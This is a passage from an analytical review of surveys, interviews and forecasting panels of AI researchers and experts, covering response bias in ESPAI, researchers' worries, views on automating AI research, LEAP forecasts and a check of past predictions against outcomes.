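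Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 per cent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average person invited, and researchers in Asia were 84 per cent as likely. The 2019 survey also over-represented academics and less-cited researchers.

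Most of these characteristics had no significant association with people's HLMI dates, so correcting for them would change little. Region is the exception, because respondents who studied in Asia gave earlier dates. They made up about 39 per cent of those who answered the HLMI question, and a rough correction for their lower response rate brings the overall date forward by less than a year. The shortage of industry researchers is more worrying than the statistics suggest, because companies build the most advanced systems and their staff see them first.

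Public records can't show whether people declined to answer because of their opinions. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, one person clearly did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other non-respondents to reply, and three did. All three expected human-level machines earlier than the mean of their groups, and two also expected them earlier than the median. Three replies are very weak evidence, but they don't support the suspicion that non-respondents are mostly sceptics.

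Katja Grace, who has led every round of ESPAI, answers the main criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. Critics object to the 15 per cent response rate, which she says is normal or better. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 per cent, but would predict about 10 per cent for a mailing list this long, and a recent survey of AI researchers of similar size got 4 per cent. These figures show that ESPAI's response rate compares well with those of other surveys, but not that the 85 per cent who didn't respond agree with those who did, which is what the critics doubt.

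Other critics thought that many respondents had skipped questions or given up. Grace's reply settles the matter for 2023. Some results are based on few answers because questions were assigned at random, but people answered 96 per cent of the ordinary questions they saw, and 95 per cent of them finished the survey. Only 73 per cent finished in 2022, so comparisons with that year are less reliable.

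People worried about AI may also have recognised the organisers' names, or followed the invitation's links to earlier surveys, and signed up in large numbers. Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. But when she tried different logos and affiliations in 2022, they had no systematic effect on response rates, and only about 10 per cent of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median probability of 5 per cent for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample.

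That check rules out the idea that activists produced the 5 per cent figure, but Grace applies it only to risk, not to timelines. The nearest equivalent for timelines is that only 7.6 per cent of respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have dominated the answers, but it also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had not made a special study of the question.

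Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, funded the survey. Grace says she had little reason to please anyone, because funding was easy to find and much of it went to respondents. Readers can check the analysis rather than rely on her motives, because AI Impacts has published the questions and the anonymised answers. Adamczewski has rerun the analysis.

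The most basic criticism is that nobody has a sound method for such forecasts, so the answers are guesses. Grace largely agrees. She calls them rough estimates and lists their inconsistency first among the survey's weaknesses, but argues that policymakers have to rely on some guess about the future and may as well hear informed ones. The answers are still evidence of what researchers expect, but they need support from other sources as evidence of what will happen. About 200 respondents to the 2023 survey gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. Grace and colleagues removed those answers, but such errors suggest that some people found the format confusing or were in a hurry.

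Grace also concedes that the organisers could measure non-response better, for example by paying some people far more than $50 and checking whether their answers differ. She ran a fourth round in 2024, but its results had not been published when she wrote.

### What AI researchers know about other people's work

AI researchers may not know how a hospital approves new equipment or what a court requires of an expert witness. The RAND review describes a group it calls economic sceptics, some of whom expect very capable AI soon but think its economic effects will take until the 2040s or later. They cite the time needed to build robots and reorganise firms, regulation, and opposition from workers and the public. Publishing at a machine-learning conference does not make a researcher an authority on any of these obstacles.

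The objection weakens the survey's answers about inequality, propaganda and faster technological progress, because those outcomes depend on who uses AI and how. It does not refute the dates, which concern only feasibility.

AI researchers have not been shown to forecast AI well. The report on the 2016 survey cites a long study of political experts whose predictions were less accurate than crude extrapolation, though it adds that technical progress is often steadier than politics and that averaged forecasts tend to beat individual ones. The RAND review describes an old pattern in which forecasters place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they are asked. The ESPAI forecasts do not follow that pattern, since the expected time until HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Only checking old forecasts against events can show whether the shorter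 estimate is more accurate.

Even forecasting only whether a machine could do a job requires some knowledge of the work. AI researchers are not surgeons, and may picture the cutting and stitching more readily than the decision to stop halfway through an operation. They expect their own occupation to be automated later than surgery, and surgeons might well predict the reverse. The survey's definitions also require machines to do the job more cheaply than people, and the cost of a machine surgeon includes insurance against its mistakes and its supervisors' wages. A hospital's finance director could estimate those costs better than most of the 2,778 participants.

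## What AI researchers say in opinion surveys and interviews

AI researchers may have a firm view of whether AI will benefit patients even if they can't say when a machine will be able to perform surgery. Several teams have asked for such views without asking for dates. In the largest study, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) analysed answers from 4,260 people. They conclude that researchers' views are much more "normal" than public debate suggests.

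The UCL team collected the names of people who had posted papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing to the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024 they emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them and offered no payment. The group is broader than ESPAI's sample of researchers who had published in leading venues, because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Of those who answered, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations, and three quarters said their jobs mostly involved AI.

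O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, counting everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from about 4 per cent of the people they invited, and AI Impacts uses this lower figure when it compares the survey unfavourably with ESPAI's 15 per cent. AI Impacts also objects that the team left out a fifth of the completed surveys and does not seem to have tried to reduce or measure non-response bias. The criticism is fair. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more willing to fill in an unpaid survey, and O'Donovan's team also assumes some self-selection. The results are a reasonable guide to which opinions are common among researchers, but differences of a few percentage points deserve little weight.

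### Hopes and worries

Of the researchers surveyed, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57 and 28 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers saw no way AI could improve people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public.

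The researchers were enthusiastic about possible improvements in education and work. They favoured government funding for AI in healthcare and education much more than for military uses. These answers support the claim that researchers see uses for AI well beyond games, including in medicine. But the researchers were asked in which ways AI *could* have a positive impact, so someone who thinks AI is almost certain to improve teaching could give the same answer as someone who puts the chance at one in ten. They also didn't have to say whether the improvement would take five years or fifty. Wanting governments to pay for medical AI is not a prediction either. Dreksler and colleagues note, in discussing their own survey, that opinion surveys also can't show how likely people are to act on their beliefs.

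In two other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, experts were also more hopeful than the public. Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw risks and benefits. The largest group, 41 per cent, saw high risks and high benefits, and another 21 per cent were simply positive. Among the public, 21 per cent saw both as high and 4 per cent were simply positive. In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared the US public with 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. The experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation.

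Researchers and the British public agreed much more about harms. Given a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The UCL team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories. The table shows the four largest categories and some others relevant to high-stakes work.

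| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Deliberate use of AI to do harm | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Errors and unreliability | 4.0% |
| Systems whose reasoning nobody can follow | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Blind trust or careless use | 3.0% |
| Loss of human skills | 2.3% |
| Too little human oversight of decisions | 1.9% |
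| Dangers in a particular field, such as health or law | 0.7% |

Specialists in AI risk are also divided over which risks are most concerning. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas of risk that concerned them most over five years, and only 26.8 per cent picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

Researchers who worry most about blind trust in AI, or about AI making decisions without human oversight, presumably expect organisations to rely on AI for important work, perhaps before it is good enough. But so few people named a particular field that the answers don't show whether researchers worry more about hospitals, courts or roads.

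Two thirds of the researchers thought developers should be responsible for what their AI systems do once in use. In medicine or law, this would shift some responsibility from the practitioner to the developer. The researchers were less concerned than the British public about the need for AI systems to explain their decisions, even though responsibility is hard to assign without an explanation.

### How "normal" the researchers are

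O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in the sense of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and not as a potential superintelligence. They base this largely on the open question, where many researchers worried about misuse and only about 3 per cent were most worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. They also criticise ESPAI for asking respondents to put a probability on extinction, which they think reveals very little about the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views.

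The 3 per cent figure is low partly because of how the UCL team asked the question and sorted the answers. Respondents could name only one main worry, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible may still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The result is therefore consistent with ESPAI, in which 58 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. The UCL team also counted existential risk separately from failures of alignment and control (4 per cent), superintelligent or sentient AI (2 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1 per cent). Together, the five categories make up at most 12 per cent of answers, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. Nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned harmful, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use, so researchers still worried more about how people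 will use AI, but the gap is much smaller than when only the 3 per cent is counted.

Critics of ESPAI are right that a median probability hides disagreement, but the survey's published individual answers show a great deal of it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay applies the word "normal" to electricity too, so the word does not mean minor. In the UCL survey, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. The team did not define AGI or mention a date, so people who expect it in 2030 and people who expect it in 2300 could both agree. In a separate survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The two results are compatible, because AGI might come from a different approach. The UCL answers are consistent with very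 large changes but give almost no information about how quickly those changes would happen.

Opinions may also have changed since the survey. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the team ran it before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

### Interviews about automating AI research

A year later, in August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Their subject was narrower, but AI systems that could do AI research might speed up progress in medicine, law and every other field. In the extreme case, called an "intelligence explosion", each generation of AI would build a better one faster than the last, until the process no longer needed people.

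The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Of these, seven had written papers found in searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts or other interviewees. Seven worked at what Field and colleagues call frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four had left such companies, nine were at universities and five worked elsewhere. Field and colleagues describe all 25 as leading researchers, though five were doctoral students. The interviewers deliberately included people with contrary views, but nearly everyone they found had a particular interest in the subject.

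Twenty of the 25 interviewees put automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, most often because it would amplify all the other risks. That share is much higher than the 3 per cent in the UCL survey, but the interviewers had raised the subject and discussed it at length before asking how it compared with other risks. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why researchers hold a view than of how many hold it.

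Seventeen interviewees described much the same path, in which AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of a research project under human direction, and finally run whole projects alone. One researcher at a frontier company thought a model that was really good at coding would be close to doing machine-learning research. ESPAI respondents, by contrast, expected the job of AI researcher to be automated later than surgery. The answers differ partly because Field and colleagues asked about systems that "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, which is much easier than doing a researcher's entire job more cheaply than a person.

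The interviewees also expected obstacles. Eleven mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, which they often expected to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student at Stanford expected slower progress in drug discovery, because proving that a drug is effective can take months or years of laboratory work. Testing AI in surgery would be slow for a similar reason.

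Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release systems that could do AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep them in-house and a fifth expected a public release. The article's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for themselves. The most common reasons given for keeping systems in-house were that a release would help competitors and that computing power was more useful for a company's own research. If companies do keep them in-house, the most capable systems might exist for some time before any hospital could use one.

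Other interviewees thought AI companies would have to sell access to their systems because they need revenue. One researcher at a frontier company added that outsiders know far more than these companies about every field except AI, so the companies would gain by trading with them. This argument is particularly strong for medicine and law, where an AI company would need doctors and lawyers to make good use of its system.

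### Laboratories, universities and regions

AI researchers agree almost unanimously that AI could improve people's lives, but they disagree about how far it will go and what to fear from it. The first finding in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the UCL survey, is that researchers "do not speak with one voice".

In the interviews, people at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. All interviewees at frontier companies said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, but a doctoral student said anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

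A former company researcher attributed the difference to experience, since people inside the laboratories had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Other interviewees said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. One professor said academics also have an incentive to criticize, because their colleagues take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. People who have worked with unreleased systems can probably better judge what AI will soon be able to do, but not how hospitals or courts will use it. Views in the two groups also overlap. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, while a researcher at a frontier company expected gradual change.

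In these interviews, the most confident people were often those building the most advanced systems, and in the UCL survey, researchers were more hopeful about AI's benefits than the public. Both findings fit poorly with another of the UCL team's conclusions. O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those further away. The survey has no separate results for frontier companies. Among researchers at firms of all kinds, 7 per cent named hype as their main worry, compared with 4 per cent of other researchers, so working in industry does not in itself make people enthusiastic about AI.

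The UCL respondents' views differed more by whether they thought AGI inevitable than by who employed them. Hype was the main worry for 10 per cent of those who did not think AGI inevitable, compared with 2 per cent of those who did. Those who thought it inevitable worried more about existential risk and alignment, but were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and asked the US government to support international work on ways to control its pace. The Attack Surface, a newsletter by Severin Field, who led the interview study, later put the number of signatories at 1,224. The wording is "notably careful and slightly vague", according to Fortune (2026), and does not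 call for an immediate slowdown. The signatures show that concern about automated AI research extends well beyond a few interviewees, but not how many employees chose not to sign. At least one signatory, Laura Weidinger, did not treat transformation as certain, and began a comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity".

Evidence about regional differences is thin and inconsistent. ESPAI respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did and, according to AI Impacts, gave higher probabilities of human extinction or disempowerment. But a professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there don't believe an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented". Other interviewees described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain.

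These accounts are compatible, since a researcher may expect machines to do every task fairly soon without expecting them to improve themselves explosively, and many people who studied in Asia now work elsewhere. The UCL survey can't settle the matter, because the team offered it only in English and just 8 per cent of respondents who named a country worked in China. If the professor is right about Chinese companies, they might bring AI into hospitals sooner than companies more interested in self-improving AI, even if their own researchers expect less of AI in the long run.

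## What repeated forecasts by a panel of experts show

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. It questions the same people about once a month and awards prizes for accuracy. Most people who took part in ESPAI or the UCL survey answered only once and gained nothing by being right. Many of LEAP's questions are about how much people will use AI, or what will change once they do, whereas ESPAI's dates are about what engineers could build.

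### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, or waves. A total of 339 experts completed at least one wave: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the US public answered the same questions.

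The organisers wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Of the roughly 4,000 people on their lists, 280 completed a survey. This response rate of about 7 per cent was roughly half ESPAI's. Others joined because an invited person recommended them. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI risk, made up 14 per cent of those invited but 28 per cent of those who answered. For employees of top AI laboratories, the shares were 18 and 8 per cent. Murphy and colleagues found that giving more weight to the under-represented groups hardly changed the results, but as with ESPAI, weighting can't correct for differences of opinion that nobody recorded.

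Each wave has five or six questions. Panellists see past data and the rule the organisers will use to settle the outcome, and they explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. For questions about a quantity, panellists usually give three values, which they think the outcome has a 25, 50 and 75 per cent chance of falling below.

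Experts receive about $167 per survey, and the accuracy prizes depend on scoring rules that reward honesty. The best-known is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who believes the chance is 30 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 30 per cent, but 0.30 by reporting 60 per cent. Exaggerating therefore reduces the prize money they can expect, at least on questions that will be settled soon. A prize for a correct forecast about 2040 is a much weaker incentive, so the organisers plan to check whether the people who do well on near-term questions hold distinctive views about the long run.

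### Work, science, medicine and driving

The table gives the median expert forecast for some of the early questions, along with the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Question | Median | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 9% or less | 30% or more |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that comes from drugs discovered with AI | 25% | 10% or less | 50% or more |
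| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% | 10% or less | 50% or more |
| The same, by 2040 | 60% | 30% or less | 81% or more |

The forecast for work hours is about adoption. People used AI in about 4.1 per cent of work hours in November 2024, so the median expert expected use to more than quadruple in six years. That starting point is uncertain, because the study behind it gives a range of 1.6 to 6.6 per cent. The panellists saw an earlier estimate of 2 per cent, which may have lowered their forecasts. The forecast doesn't distinguish between a doctor who uses AI to choose a treatment and one who uses it to tidy a letter.

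For drugs, the organisers count only those discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. A drug could count even if people ran every trial and made every decision about its approval, so the forecast covers drug discovery, not patient care. Experts gave lower figures than the public for 2027 but higher ones for 2040, presumably because they knew how long a new drug takes to reach the market.

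The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one of them when the panel answered. The panel's forecast is now out of date, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that AI experts in general expected slower progress than occurred.

Driving is the clearest example of a high-stakes practice in the early waves. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20 per cent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. ESPAI's date for truck drivers is later, about 2035, and concerns only feasibility, but a machine that replaced truck drivers would have to handle every route, whereas a taxi company can choose the streets where its cars operate.

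Opinions about driving varied enormously. Murphy and colleagues turned each expert's three values into a full probability distribution and averaged the distributions, much as Grace and colleagues averaged curves for ESPAI. The middle half of the combined distribution for ride-hailing runs from 7 to 46 per cent of trips. They then divided the spread into two parts, using a standard identity:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

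The first term measures how unsure individual experts are, and the second measures how much they disagree. Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, individual uncertainty accounted for 49 per cent of the variance and disagreement for 51 per cent, so about half the variance would remain even if all the experts had the same central forecast.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. This is surprising because, in interviews by Field and colleagues, people at frontier companies expected a smoother path to automated AI research than academics did. The panel may include too few people from frontier companies to show this difference, since only 20 of its 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The heads of these companies expected more of AI than the panel did. In January 2025, for example,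 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

The written answers help explain the caution. One expert thought unexpected barriers would slow AI's effects in many fields, writing that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". Another argued that speeding up one part of the economy makes the remaining bottlenecks more costly, just as a blocked Suez Canal would cost more if world shipping surged.

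### The Technological Richter Scale

The organisers compared AI with earlier inventions using the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the American writer and forecaster Nate Silver. It ranks technologies by their effect on society, and its top level, 10, is for changes as large as the rise of humans. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panellists divided 100 per cent probability among the levels that AI might have reached by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute published the 2026 averages for levels 8 to 10, and subtracting these from 100 per cent gives the combined probability for the lower levels.

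| Level AI reaches by 2040 | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower: at most a technology of the decade | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the printing press | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, up from 63 per cent in 2025. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also use electricity as an example of a transformative technology, so this is among the most direct evidence for the common claim. The forecast is about AI's effects by a given date, not just about what is feasible. In 2025 the public gave the same outcome a 43 per cent chance.

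Comparing AI with electricity doesn't show which kinds of work it would change. AI could reach level 8 by changing offices, schools and entertainment, even if courts and operating theatres stayed much as they are. Panellists also had to weigh very different kinds of effect on one scale, so two who agreed about everything AI would do might still disagree about whether it mattered more than the car.

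Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. It rose more among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89, and hardly at all among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. These changes are modest. Nearly three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15 per cent raised it by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered it by more than one. The change is clearer in the level that people thought most likely. The share of returning experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 per cent.

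### A date for AGI that leaves out physical work

In the same 2026 wave, the organisers asked about artificial general intelligence, which they defined as an AI system on sale that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would have to do this on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and could cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour.

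The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent chance and a median date of 2047.

The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (80 per cent times one half), not an even chance. Interpolating between the published dates puts an even chance in the late 2050s. Both figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

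The definition would cover most of a lawyer's work and much of a radiologist's, but not a surgeon's, a nurse's or a driver's, so the date is not a direct forecast of when machines could do those last three jobs. Even in law, a system could qualify as AGI and still be too expensive for most firms to use. But panellists evidently didn't think AI had to meet this standard to transform society, because they gave it a 70 per cent chance of having an effect as large as electricity's by 2040.

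### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

In the best-known result from the first wave, experts gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of that year, whether or not anyone used it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a good literature review and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days and develops new cures for cancer without help.

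The organisers asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 28 per cent for the slow scenario and 23 per cent for the rapid one, which leaves about half for the moderate one. The first version of the white paper presented these shares as probabilities, although the organisers had not asked how likely each scenario was.

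Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55 per cent of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55 per cent chance of winning the election. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't. The organisers scored answers by squared error, so the forecaster's best answer was the average share:

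*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

With *p* at 23 per cent, *a* at 90 per cent and *b* at 20 per cent, the formula gives 36 per cent. If a forecaster expected the same *a* and *b* but answered 23 per cent, the formula implies that they gave rapid progress only about a 4 per cent chance. A forecaster's answer is certain to equal the probability they give to rapid progress only if they expect the whole panel to recognise it when it happens and nobody to see it when it doesn't. Otherwise, the two are equal only if the panel's expected mistakes in each direction happen to cancel out.

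Probably few panellists did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted to simply giving the probability of each scenario instead. The answers are therefore a mix of probabilities and predicted shares, and nobody can now tell which are which.

By early December 2025, the LEAP team had corrected the white paper, which now states that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended the design because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, and a vote gives the organisers a result to score forecasts against. He also argued that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error doesn't undermine the rest of the report, but thought the organisers should have asked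 for the probability directly and added a separate question that they could score.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, which might have led panellists to think of large advances as normal. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help. Forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism expected one in about 2035. A LEAP author replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Later progress in programming has weakened Bouchard's objection. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take an expert about three hours, with 80 per cent success. The objection is stronger for household robots, which have to work in unfamiliar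 kitchens.

The 23 per cent figure is too ambiguous to quote as a probability, but on any plausible reading, the average expert in 2025 did not think rapid progress by 2030 was the most likely outcome. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) similarly argues that the published summary of a later wave lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter, because it supplies the panel's superforecasters and the wave's forecasts were about when AI would beat them.

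### Harm, health and daily life

The organisers have since made better use of the scenarios by asking panellists to assume that AI progress by 2030 is slow or rapid, and then to forecast other outcomes. These forecasts don't depend on how likely anyone thinks each scenario is, but a world with rapid progress might also differ from one with slow progress in ways that have little to do with AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' forecasts of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. With no assumption about progress, the figure was 2 per cent, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

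Experts thought a smaller disaster much more likely. They gave a 62 per cent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They mentioned transport accidents less often. Such infrastructure errors can do this much harm only if people rely on AI in important systems, so the forecast implies widespread adoption in at least some high-stakes work. Governments might hinder that adoption, however, as the median expert saw an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

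The panel also expected more people to use AI for companionship. In 2025, about 6 per cent of adults said they used AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support or something similar. The median expert expected this share to reach 15 per cent by 2030 and 30 per cent by 2040. In the 2026 wave, 68 per cent of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. However, 58 per cent of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 37 per cent of the public.

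The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises health forecasts from a wave held in June and July 2026. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. For US life expectancy, now 79 years, the forecasts for 2100 were 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

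These differences are very large, but many forecasters doubted that new drugs would do much to reduce deaths from the three diseases in the near term. They thought people die of these diseases mainly because of poverty and inadequate health systems, and some expected AI to help by reducing poverty instead. Forecasters also did not expect longer lives to be happier. When people worldwide rated their lives from 0 to 10 in 2025, the average was 5.44, and most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, whether AI progressed slowly or rapidly. Forecasters pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly changed the average either.

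## How past forecasts compare with what happened

The first ESPAI was ten years ago, so some of the dates it forecast have passed. AI has also reached a few milestones decades before researchers expected. Each forecast in the table is the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task. The 2016 forecasts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2023 forecasts from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 forecast from ESPAI's fourth round, whose results Todd cites.

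| Milestone | Forecast (survey year) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 (2016) | A program beat leading professionals in 2019, outside the tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 (2016) | A program outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 (2016), about 2030 (2023) | Robots were still far slower in 2022 |
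| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used software | About 2030 to 2033 (2023) | Largely reached in 2025, with people reviewing the patches |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 (2016) | Reached in 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 (2016), 2045 (2023) | Partly reached in 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023), about 2054 (2024) | Reached in 2026 |

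The forecasts for games were fairly good. The poker program Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described in *Science* in 2019, won money from professionals over 10,000 hands. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached StarCraft's top league the same year, but the ESPAI question specified a program that plays from video of the screen and beats the best players half the time. AlphaStar received data through a special interface, and its rank doesn't show that it could beat the best players that often.

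Laundry folding is the clearest case of researchers expecting too much. In 2022 SpeedFolding, a robot from the University of California, Berkeley, folded 30 to 40 garments an hour. This was several times faster than earlier robots, but a shop employee folds at a rate of well over 60 an hour.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software in six months. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's questions from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. The best student that year scored 90.

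The table may make researchers look more cautious than they were, because it can't yet show which of their later dates were too early. The 2016 respondents, for example, expected machines to be able to do a surgeon's work by 2053. If machines can do it sooner, we will know then that the forecast was too late, but we can't know that it was too early until 2053 has passed. Forecasts whose dates have already passed are a fairer test because they could have been wrong in either direction.

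### Mathematics

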